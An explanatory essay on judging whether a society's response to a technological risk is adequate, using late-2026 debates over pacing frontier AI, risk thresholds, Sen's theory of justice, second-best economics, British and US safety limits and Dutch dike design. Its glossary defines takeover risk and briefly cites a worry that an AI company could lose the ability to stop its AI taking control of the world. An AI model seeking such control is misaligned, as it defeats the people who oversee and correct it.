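# How to Judge Whether a Society's Response to a Technological Risk Is Adequate

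## What it means to call a response adequate

A society's response to a technological risk is everything it does about that risk: laws, treaties, company practice, research, preparation and public pressure. To call the response adequate is to claim that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. At the end of 2026, people disputed such a claim about artificial intelligence. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI and announced that his company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) called this a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

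Lifland's group wants more, but that does not make the verdict true. The group is the AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and according to Semafor's *View* it advocates a temporary pause of frontier AI research by the United States and China together. Lifland and Amodei hope for similar outcomes. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland uses the same words for his own aim. They disagree about what it takes to get there, which Lifland puts at many years of slowdown. So the verdict is true if "very small" means a definite level of risk, if reaching that level does take years of slowdown, and if the announced steps yield much less. Each of those conditions needs its own term.

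### The definition

The response may be a single measure, such as one company's delay, or the sum of what all governments and companies do. The *target* is the level of remaining risk that the response has to reach, together with a period and a degree of confidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. It gives an example of a target from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can check a design against this target because it specifies the harm, the maximum probability and the unit of exposure.

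AI companies have usually been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety policies and gave one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. That developer promises in its policy to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but doesn't define that level. The graders asked for the maximum risk the company would accept, if possible as a probability and a severity.

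The *baseline* is what would happen without the response. Measuring how much a response achieves requires one, and some targets refer to it directly. Koessler and colleagues, for example, mention a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage. Whether a system meets such a limit can depend on the baseline chosen. If a company assumes that its rivals have already released similar systems, it will find that its own adds little risk. Ten companies can each reach this conclusion while the total risk from their systems rises.

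With these terms the definition fits on one line. Response R is adequate for target T, on model M, if

$$P_M(\text{risk under } R \le T) \ge c$$

A response R is adequate if, under model M, the probability that R keeps the risk within T is at least c. M describes how the danger arises and how each measure affects it, T is the highest remaining risk that counts as acceptable over the stated period, and c is the required confidence, such as 90%.

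It is easy to confuse two probabilities here. The risk is usually the probability of a catastrophe within the period, while the confidence c is how sure anyone can be of that probability. Suppose the target is a risk of at most 0.1%, with 90% confidence. An analyst thinks that a response leaves a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, but concedes a one-in-five chance that the true risk is far above 0.1%. The response fails even though the analyst's best guess is within the target, because the analyst can be at most 80% confident that the risk is that low.

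Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a response and still disagree about its adequacy, because they may use a different T, M or c. The definition also limits how likely the risk is to exceed the target, but not by how much. Suppose the target is 0.1% and a response leaves a risk of 0.05% with 90% probability and 20% otherwise. The response passes at 90% confidence, yet the average remaining risk is about 2%, twenty times the target. Someone who worries about such cases should demand a higher c or apply the target to the average.

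Koessler and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection, which is that estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. They add that a numerical limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which extra safety measures become necessary, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. These problems are a good reason to distrust any verdict that depends on a small difference, but a weaker reason to leave the target unstated because, as Koessler and colleagues also note, a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk remains is acceptable. Habicht and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation designs for adequacy, plausibility and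 probability of public health programme performance*, argued that the precision an evaluation needs depends on who will decide and on what kind of decision follows. A rough estimate is enough to show that a response misses its target by a wide margin.

Suppose a technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe over thirty years if society does nothing in response. A set of laws cuts this to 2%, which is still twenty times the target of 0.1%.

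The laws have cut the risk by 80%, from 10% to 2%, but the remaining risk is still twenty times the target of 0.1%. The 80% figure is accurate but misleading, because people may take it to mean that most of the work is done. Reaching the target takes a hundredfold reduction, and the laws have achieved a fivefold one. A second set of measures that cut the remaining risk by the same proportion would bring it to 0.4%, and a third would bring it to 0.08%, which is within the target. If the society had instead set a target of 3%, and had enough confidence in the estimate of 2%, the original laws would have been adequate.

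### Activity, improvement, proportion and the best option

People often defend a response as adequate, or attack it as inadequate, on grounds that bear on some other question.

The most common of these is activity. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The work may well have been worth the time, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many issues remain or how likely a thief now is to obtain the company's models. Established practice in risk management is to work until risk falls to a given level, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes mitigation as reducing risk until it is acceptable. A society's response can therefore be inadequate despite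 a great deal of work, and doing nothing can be adequate if the baseline risk is already within the target.

Improvement is measured against the baseline, so a response can improve things greatly and still miss its target, as the invented laws did. Lifland can therefore grant the improvement and deny the adequacy without contradiction. Häggström (2026) does the same, more harshly, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He estimates that one of Anthropic's commitments might give humanity just under three months, and says he would normally be grateful for them, but calls the offer inadequate. It also matters which baseline a claimed improvement is measured against, because if a danger is growing, a useful measure can leave people safer than they would have been without it but less safe than they were last year.

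Arguments from proportion compare the effort on one risk with the effort on another. *Out Of Control* (2026), an opinion piece in the Orlando Sentinel, complains that people are by most measures doing less to govern the threat from AI than they once did about nuclear weapons. This shows that the AI response is inadequate only if the nuclear response was adequate and the two dangers need about the same effort. The piece undermines the first assumption by describing a nuclear stockpile able to make the surface of the planet uninhabitable several times over. The second assumption can fail because some risks cost more to remove than others, so equal spending can be too much for one and far too little for another. Such comparisons are better suited to showing that a society is inconsistent, or that it could save more lives by moving money from one risk to another.

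A related mistake is to judge a response by how much those who undertake it give up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a reasonable measure of the company's sacrifice, but a close race does not shorten the time the safety work takes.

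The best available response is harder to distinguish from an adequate one, because regulators sometimes treat the best available as adequate. Koessler and colleagues' criteria for acceptable risk include that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" and that the operator has used the best available technology. Both criteria depend on what is feasible or affordable, so an operator can meet either one and still leave a risk well above a given numerical target. Similarly, the most careful company in an industry may not be careful enough. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's practices will spread to its competitors in what he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, competitors that matched it would be inadequate too.

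Calling a response inadequate is useful even when no better one is available, because calling it adequate would hide the choice that society faces. If no available measure brings a technology's risk within the target, a society can forgo the technology until one does, or it can openly accept a higher risk.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. ("Model" here means a computer program that has learned from data, and is unrelated to the M in the definition of adequacy.) Developers produce a model in a *training run*, the computation that turns a large body of data into a working system. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and developers and regulators measure training runs by their total FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes stricter duties on providers of general-purpose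 models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Koessler and colleagues consider this total a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and can be forecast early. It is imperfect partly because of *algorithmic progress*, improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) means that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum. At one end, AI does routine work for companies, such as writing code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", models would build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually every task.

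*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. *Takeover risk* is the probability that misaligned AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. Häggström refers to this outcome when he writes of a level of capability beyond which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world for purposes of its own.

### The procedure

The economist Noah Smith wrote in his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026) that "nobody really knows what precautions will be sufficient" against the gravest dangers of AI. A procedure for judging adequacy can show whether a dispute is about the target, the model or what a measure will achieve in practice, though it cannot supply the missing knowledge. People settle these three kinds of dispute in different ways.

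Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies first define the acceptable risk, then map the pathways that lead to harm, and then use the map to derive the safety measures that would keep the risk below the limit. The same order works for judging a whole society's response, with further steps to account for the difference between measures on paper and their effects.

1. Name the risk, the response under judgement and the baseline.
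2. Set the target: how much risk may remain, over what period and with what confidence, given what it costs to go lower.
3. Choose a model of a sufficient response, which is an account of the actions that would reach the target, on what scale and by when, and of why they would work. Where experts disagree, choose several.
4. Work back from the target to what has to happen by each date, and pick out the necessary conditions, without which no response could reach it.
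5. Estimate what the actual response will deliver, allowing for actors whom it does not reach, for those who break the rules and for late starts.
6. Measure the gap between what the response delivers and what the target requires. If there is one, add measures and return to step 5.
7. Test the verdict by changing the assumptions and by trying the method on past cases with known outcomes, then give the verdict together with the model it rests on.

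## Why the judgement needs a model of a sufficient response

People often say that a society is doing too little about a technology without having worked out what would be enough. Step 3 of the procedure requires them to work this out.

1. To call a response insufficient is to say that it falls short.
2. It falls short of a requirement, which is whatever a response must do to reach the target.
3. Nobody can read that requirement off the target alone. It follows only from an account of how the danger arises and which actions would keep it within the target.
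4. So anyone who calls a response insufficient relies on such an account, stated or unstated.

The first two premises spell out what the word means, but the third is open to doubt. A doctor can see from a thermometer that a treatment is failing without knowing of any treatment that would work. If a town aims for no more than one flood a century and has had three in ten years, its defences are almost certainly inadequate. The residents can know this without knowing how high a wall they need. In both cases people observe the result and compare it directly with the target.

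A catastrophe that has never happened and could happen only once leaves no record to count, so someone has to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose an analyst puts it at 2%, against a target of 0.1%, and knows of no response that would do better. If she got the 2% from a list of ways the harm could still come about, she already has a requirement for a sufficient response, which is that it must deal with most of the items on the list. If the 2% is a hunch, the verdict is no more reliable than the hunch, and nobody can learn from it what to add to the response.

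The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form. To judge a response inadequate, a critic needs only a partial model of a sufficient response, enough to name something that every sufficient response must do and that this one fails to do.

### Three verdicts

How complete a model people need depends on what they want to claim. To say that response A is better than response B, they only have to compare the two. To say that A is insufficient, they need to identify one necessary condition that A doesn't meet. To say that A is sufficient, they need a model that covers every serious route to harm.

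Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus, and the target is at most a 1% chance of an outbreak over ten years. An analyst estimates the chance of an outbreak over that period at 4% from theft and 3% from accidental release by staff. The government then imposes a rule on locks and guards that stops theft completely. Accidents alone still leave a 3% risk, so the rule is insufficient. The analyst could have reached this verdict without considering theft, and any routes she has overlooked wouldn't change it, because they could only add to the risk.

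Suppose a second rule cuts the risk of accidents to 0.5%. The risk from the routes on her list is now within the target, so she declares the two rules sufficient. But she has overlooked the chance that an employee releases the virus on purpose. If that chance is 2%, she is wrong, even though her estimates for theft and accidents were correct.

The difference comes from a simple fact about probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability, with the response in place, that harm comes about by route $i$, then

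$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The total risk is at least the risk from the largest single route and at most the sum of the risks from all routes. If the risk from even one route is above the target, the response is insufficient. Proving that a response is sufficient requires an upper limit on the total risk, and therefore some estimate for every route, including those nobody has thought of.

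The required confidence makes a response even easier to judge inadequate, because serious doubt about a single route can be enough to fail a response that is probably sufficient. Critics should therefore say whether they mean that a response is probably too weak or only that nobody can be confident enough in it.

A proof of insufficiency from a partial model can go wrong if the estimate for any route doesn't allow for everything else society does about the risk. If the country has a vaccine ready that would stop most outbreaks, a leak will usually end before it becomes an outbreak, and the 3% estimate is too high. A critic who insisted that the laboratory must prevent more accidents would have mistaken one way of reducing the risk for a necessary condition.

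Philosophers have met the same asymmetry in debates about justice. In *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, Robeyns (2010) discusses the belief, which she finds common in liberal societies after decades of feminist change, that women and men there now enjoy full justice. She argues that nobody can assess this belief without principles that state when a society is just in this respect. People who hold the belief do need the full set of principles to support it. Robeyns adds that people who deny it must also spell out clear principles and show that society fails to meet them. If she means the full set, she asks too much, because they only need to show that society violates one principle.

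### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known argument against starting from a model of success. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he criticises a tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls and Robert Nozick, that begins by describing a perfectly just society. He argues that such a description is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which of two imperfect societies is more just.

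A description of the ideal isn't sufficient for comparing societies, because they can depart from it in many ways, such as by restricting liberty or distributing goods unfairly, and the description doesn't show how to weigh one departure against another. Someone who thinks the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world hasn't said how she ranks a Picasso against a Van Gogh. The description isn't necessary either. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. By the same reasoning, officials choosing between two laws on a dangerous technology should compare the laws, and can leave it to others to work out what a perfect response would look like.

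Sen is right about choosing between A and B, but a verdict on adequacy is a different sort of claim. Kilimanjaro is about 5,900 metres high and McKinley about 6,200. We can't tell whether Kilimanjaro exceeds 6,000 metres from its rank below McKinley or from the height of Everest. We have to measure it against the 6,000-metre mark. A target for risk is a mark of this kind. Several responses may reach it, and none has to be the best possible, so a model of a sufficient response is more modest than the ideals Sen rejects.

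Sen's own treatment of injustice fits the weakened argument well. He notes that people with very different ideas of a perfectly just society can agree that one with large-scale hunger or widespread illiteracy is deficient. They can agree because the absence of mass hunger is a necessary condition of justice on all their accounts. Critics of a technology policy can likewise call it insufficient, without settling which model of a sufficient response is right, if it fails a requirement that every serious model shares. Sen also accepts that some questions will stay open, such as exactly how much tax a country should put on petrol, but denies that this weakens the judgement that famine in a prosperous world is unjust. Similarly, a rough estimate of what a sufficient response requires can show that a policy falls far short of it.

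Several replies to Sen try to show that even a comparison needs an ideal. A review in La Vie des idées objects that mountains have a familiar measure, their height, whereas for justice, choosing the measure, such as liberty or collective happiness, is part of the problem. Robeyns compares two welfare states. In one, many people work for low pay with little protection. In the other, wages and benefits are decent but long-term unemployment is higher. Which is more just depends on whether poverty or being trapped without work is worse, and she observes that people who argue about this appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity.

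Measures against a technological risk are hard to compare for the same reason. One law may reduce accidents and another deliberate misuse, so ranking them requires some view of how much accidents and misuse each contribute to the harm. But these replies show only that a comparison needs a standard. Sen can accept that, because we can apply a standard to two options without knowing the best possible one, just as a surveyor can measure two mountains without knowing the height of the highest.

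A third reply from Robeyns is stronger. She supposes that justice can be scored from 0 to 100 and that a society at 50 can move to state B, which scores 70, or to state S, which scores 55. B is the better of the two, but a society that moves there can never get past 80, while one that moves to S can go on to reach 95. She concludes that reformers need a map of the whole route, including the goal.

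The example doesn't strictly require knowledge of the perfect state, since someone could compare the two end points, 80 and 95. That changes when the society has a target. If it has to reach 90, only the step to S keeps that target within reach, while the step to B permanently rules it out despite looking like greater progress. Someone who compared only B and S as they stand would miss this.

The route through S is also risky, because the society might get stuck at 55. If the move from B to 80 is certain, S has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting from S to 95 is above 62.5%. Advocates of a slow route to a sufficient response should therefore give their audience an estimate of that chance.

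Defenders of Rawls make a similar point. Rawls divided the theory of justice into ideal theory, which describes the just society, and non-ideal theory, which deals with existing injustice. *Justice in Theory and Practice*, which draws on a 2010 article by the philosopher A. John Simmons, presents non-ideal theory as the search for steps in a transition towards justice that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. On this reading, whether a step is good depends partly on where it leads, so the goal has to be worked out first. Similarly, a climber who wants to reach the highest summit cares less about which of two lower peaks is taller than about which is on a route to the top.

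Robeyns agrees with Sen that political philosophers have spent too much effort on the ideal and too little on practical change. She also thinks that a vague or incomplete ideal can be useful, and that people who disagree about the ideal can each work from their own version.

### The second best

If a society has a model of a sufficient response but can carry out only part of it, carrying out more of it is not always better. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem that shows why, the *general theory of second best*.

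Suppose each unit of an invented factory's product costs 40 to make and does 60 worth of damage to the neighbours through pollution. The first unit is worth about 200 to buyers, and each further unit is worth 1 less. Production is worthwhile until the value to buyers falls to 100, the full cost of a unit, which happens at 100 units. To reach that output, an economist would recommend a pollution charge of 60, to make the producer pay for the damage, and competition, to keep the price down to cost. For each combination of these policies, the table gives the benefit to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution.

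| Policies in force | Units produced | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (an uncharged monopoly) | 80 | 4,800 |
| Competition only | 160 | 3,200 |
| Pollution charge only | 50 | 3,750 |
| Both | 100 | 5,000 |

Introducing competition and charging for pollution together improve on doing nothing, but either policy alone makes things worse. The monopolist produces less than competing firms would in order to keep the price high, which also limits pollution. Competition alone would increase production while polluting is still free, and a charge alone would further reduce production that the monopolist has already cut.

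Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is more general. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets it out as a problem of maximising some quantity $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ under a limit $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$. In economics, $F$ is social welfare, the $x_i$ are amounts of different goods, and $G$ describes what the economy can produce. At the optimum,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n} \quad \text{for every } i$$

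where $F_i$ is the extra welfare from a little more of good $i$, and $G_i$ is the productive capacity that it uses up. The rate at which people would willingly exchange two goods then equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that something prevents this for the first good, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k$ different from 1. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The reason is that changing the amount of any other good can now also ease or aggravate the distortion in the first. The best that society can still achieve may therefore depart from the original optimum everywhere.

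The theorem supports Sen on one point, since it means that nobody can rank responses by how closely they resemble the ideal. In an example of Sen's that Wiens quotes, a person who prefers red wine to white may like either one better than a mixture, although the mixture is in a sense closer to red. But the theorem is as much a problem for anyone who wants to improve matters one measure at a time without a model, because whether a measure helps can depend on which others are in force.

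People also overstate the theory of second best. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra stress that approximating the ideal is sound in many circumstances, and that Lipsey and Lancaster showed only that the second-best option need not resemble the best one. Whether approximation is sound depends on how the parts work together. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes who can get only one of two remedies should take it, because each helps independently of the other. But if one pill treats a heart condition and another controls the first pill's severe side effects, a patient may be worse off taking either pill alone than taking neither.

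Thresholds cause a separate problem. In another of the paper's examples, a saver is advised to put an extra 1,000 dollars into a retirement fund but has only 900. If the government matches every dollar, contributing 900 is a good choice. If it pays a bonus only on contributions of 1,000 or more, the saver gets no bonus for contributing 900.

The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the theorem concerns the ratios between quantities and reveals little about whether to try to get close to an ideal in general. *Assessing Ideal Theories* likewise concludes that an ideal can still be an appropriate target for reform, although the theorem affects how people should identify that target.

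A model of a sufficient response has to include how its measures depend on each other. If a government adopts three parts of a five-part plan, the combined effect of those three has to be estimated separately, not assumed to be three-fifths of the whole. It could be close to the full effect, close to zero, or negative.

### When no feasible response is enough

Sometimes no feasible response would reach the target. Suppose engineers discover that a large dam may fail within weeks, and the target is at most a 1% chance that more than a hundred people die. Doing nothing leaves a 30% chance, partly lowering the water leaves 10%, and evacuating the valley leaves 4%, because some people will refuse to go. Draining the reservoir would solve the problem but takes three months.

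Every available response is inadequate here, but a government that evacuates the valley doesn't deserve blame for the remaining 4%. A government that knew all this and only lowered the water would. A response is inadequate if it falls short of a target, whereas people are blameworthy if they could have done better, had reason to know it, and could fairly have been asked to bear the burden. An official who ignores every warning about the dam is therefore still to blame even if a neighbouring country repairs it and the response as a whole is adequate.

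Blame also depends on when a sufficient response was feasible. If inspectors had warned the ministry ten years earlier, when there was plenty of time for repairs, a sufficient response was feasible then, and whoever rejected it is partly responsible for the fact that none is feasible now. Calling the present response inadequate draws attention to those earlier decisions.

Claims that something is infeasible deserve scrutiny. Draining the reservoir in a week is physically impossible, but evacuating the valley may be called "impossible" only because the governor expects to lose the next election over it. An outside adviser may reasonably plan around the governor's refusal, but the governor can't use it as an excuse, because it is his own choice.

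Once we know that no feasible response will reach the target, Sen's comparisons are the right tool for choosing the best feasible one. The model of a sufficient response still has two uses. It helps people recognise a step that would rule out a sufficient response later, like the move to state B in Robeyns's example. It also shows which obstacle to work on, such as the lack of a faster way to drain a reservoir. But because of the problem of the second best, it doesn't show what the best feasible response looks like.

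### A worked-out plan as a floor

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed account of how the United States could steer AI development up to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text but is not listed as an author, presented it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He complains that other proposals amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting to events, and argues that to regulate or react "you need to know what you're aiming for".

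He also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo justified publishing the plan as a way to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, weaken safety rules to compete with China, or retrain workers, people should ask whether the politician has a vision of where all this ends up, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A. If it isn't, they should consider demanding something better.

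The floor is set by comparison with Plan A, which doesn't need to be ideal or even sufficient. If Plan A is available and leaves less risk than a rival proposal, with acceptable downsides, then the rival is not the best option. The test also requires people to complete their proposals. Someone who favours a ban on data centres has to explain how long it will last and what should happen afterwards, and a gap in the answer may show that the proposal fails a necessary condition.

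However, a proposal can pass this test by being as good as Plan A and still be inadequate, because nobody has shown that Plan A covers every serious route to harm. Plan A is presented as the best course of action its authors can come up with.

Failing the test can also mean little, because a plan sets a floor only if society can carry it out. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% without action. A complete plan would cut it to 2% but has a 5% chance of adoption. A modest law would cut it to 12% and has a 60% chance. Campaigning for the plan leaves an expected risk of 19.1%, and campaigning for the law leaves 15.2%. An advocate who can back only one should back the law, even though it falls below the floor. The law would still be inadequate for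 a target of 1%, and politicians who could adopt the complete plan but choose not to could not use its low chance of adoption as an excuse.

The test also suits whole strategies better than single measures. A programme to retrain workers could well be part of a plan for the entire transition rather than a rival to it, so it is fairer to ask whether some sufficient plan would include the programme, and whether it would still help if the rest of that plan never came about. In the scenario, analysts warn that if America alone slowed its AI research, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. If they are right, a measure that helps as part of an agreement could do harm without one.

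The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could supply a plan of this kind. In a 1955 essay on whether humanity can survive its own technology, quoted in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he wrote that nobody can predict the transformations ahead, that most first guesses about them are wrong, and that asking in advance for "a complete recipe would be unreasonable". He put his hope in a long sequence of small, correct decisions.

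This is a good reason to distrust a timetable that runs to 2040, but a weaker reason to do without a model, because people need some idea of what a small decision should achieve to judge whether it is correct. Small decisions also work best where mistakes show up early and can be reversed, which people can't count on if they might not recover from the first serious mistake. A plan can also leave room for correction. Alexander says that the AI Futures Project regards its schedule as provisional and would recommend going slower or faster if evidence in the 2030s supported doing so.

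## Setting the target: how much risk, at what cost

The second step is to decide how much risk may remain. Some regulators, engineers and economists start from the risks people already live with, some set a limit on the risk anyone should have to bear, and others keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth. Their answers can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

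### What people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, a method economists call *revealed preference*. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, driving and flying with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits, and that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. A regulator could then give a new technology the same risk limit as an old one with similar benefits.

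Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this approach in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). Behaviour shows what people want only if they know the risks and have alternatives, and a miner in a town with one employer may have neither. The method also assumes that whatever society tolerated in the past was right. More fundamentally, they argued that people choose between options and accept a risk only as part of the option they choose. A driver accepts a car's danger because of its speed and price, but would refuse the same danger if a safer car cost no more.

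The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig had faced a similar problem when he advised his government on flood defence. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he considered valuing lives by what the state already spent to save them, for example at railway crossings and in factories. The state spent very large sums per life in a few cases that caught the public imagination, but elsewhere refused small sums that would have saved many people. He thought a deliberate decision should rest on a figure people could defend as a norm, and that the average of past practice did not qualify.

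More recent figures show a similar inconsistency. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk from Covid-19 of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 0.3% risk of death should be worth 30,000 dollars per person, or about a third of annual GDP per head. By that measure, the country spent about an eighth of what its own value of life would justify. The victims' ages and the deaths that the measures failed to prevent may explain part of the gap. Even so, a target based on what the country spent would be very different from one based on the value it places on a life.

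### Official limits

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes three kinds of criterion: a fixed limit based on everyone's right to a certain level of protection, a comparison of costs and benefits, and a requirement to use the best available technology.

HSE sees a drawback in using any one of these approaches alone. Fixed limits can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases and impose disproportionate costs. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any danger to a few people. Requiring the best technology can ignore cost altogether, so that furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

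HSE therefore combines them. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below a lower limit, it is "broadly acceptable" and usually needs no further action. In between, people may tolerate it for the sake of the benefits if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE traces that phrase to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about the roof and sides of a mine road, in which the judges weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

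| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

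These figures partly reflect past behaviour. The limit for large accidents comes from the risk posed by the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries keep risks well below them. In construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British workers died at work in 1999/2000. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the framework's principles.

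The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a relative limit in 1986. Its general aim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), was that people should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power. The NRC defined "significant" with two numerical goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The goals were a policy statement without the force of regulation, but they influenced later rules.

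A relative limit is easy to explain and doesn't require putting a price on a life. But it applies to each technology separately, so a thousand technologies that each added 0.1% to the risk of accidental death would together double it.

### How annual risk accumulates

Official limits are usually annual, while people who worry about catastrophe tend to think in decades or centuries. If the risk is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is

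$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63%. To keep the risk over a century to 0.1%, a society has to hold the annual risk to about 1 in 100,000.

Any constant annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the end, so long-term safety requires the annual risk to keep falling. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time stays below 1.5%. Society faces some dangers only once, such as the first use of an untested system, so their risk doesn't build up year after year. But postponing them may leave society exposed to other dangers for longer.

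### The best height for a dike

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But the records suggested no practical upper limit to how high the sea could rise, so a dike of any height would leave some risk. Van Dantzig asked at what height raising the dikes further would cost more than the losses it avoided.

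The simplest version of his calculation starts from a dike of height $h_0$.

1. Raising it to height $h$ costs $I_0 + k(h-h_0)$, where $I_0$ is the cost of starting work and $k$ the cost of each extra metre.
2. The chance that the sea rises above the dike in a given year is $p(h) = p_0\,e^{-\alpha(h-h_0)}$, where $p_0$ is the chance at the present height. Each extra metre divides the chance by the same factor, $e^{\alpha}$.
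3. A flood destroys property worth $V$, so the expected loss is $p(h)V$ a year.
4. At a discount rate of $\delta$, an endless series of such losses is worth $p(h)V/\delta$ today. Since property also grows in value, van Dantzig took $\delta$ to be the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth.

The total cost is therefore

$$C(h) = I_0 + k(h-h_0) + \frac{p(h)V}{\delta}$$

It is lowest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves:

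$$\frac{dC}{dh} = k - \frac{\alpha\,p(h)\,V}{\delta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{k\,\delta}{\alpha V}$$

The best flood probability $p^*$ is higher if dikes are expensive or people discount the future heavily, and lower if there is more to lose or each metre added to the dikes reduces the risk more.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* gives the values that the government's Delta Committee used for South Holland: $k$ = 40.1 million guilders per metre, $\delta$ = 1.5% a year, $V$ = 24.2 billion guilders and $1/\alpha$ = 0.33 metres. The formula then gives a flood probability of about 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000, and a height of 5.83 metres. The table applies the same formulas to other heights, with costs in millions of guilders.

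| Height | Chance of a flood per year | Cost of raising the dike | Present value of expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m (no change) | 1 in 50 | 0 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 3.65 m | 1 in 170 | 126 | 9,630 | 9,760 |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 m (best) | 1 in 125,000 | 213 | 13 | 227 |
| 8.00 m | 1 in 89 million | 300 | 0.02 | 300 |

Dutch politicians chose 1 in 10,000. On these figures, another 83 centimetres would have cost 33 million guilders and saved 148 million. But van Dantzig knew that no formula could settle the decision alone, because he had no good way to include the value of human lives or the disorder and shock that a flood causes. He proposed multiplying $V$ by a factor to cover them and left the responsible authorities to choose the factor.

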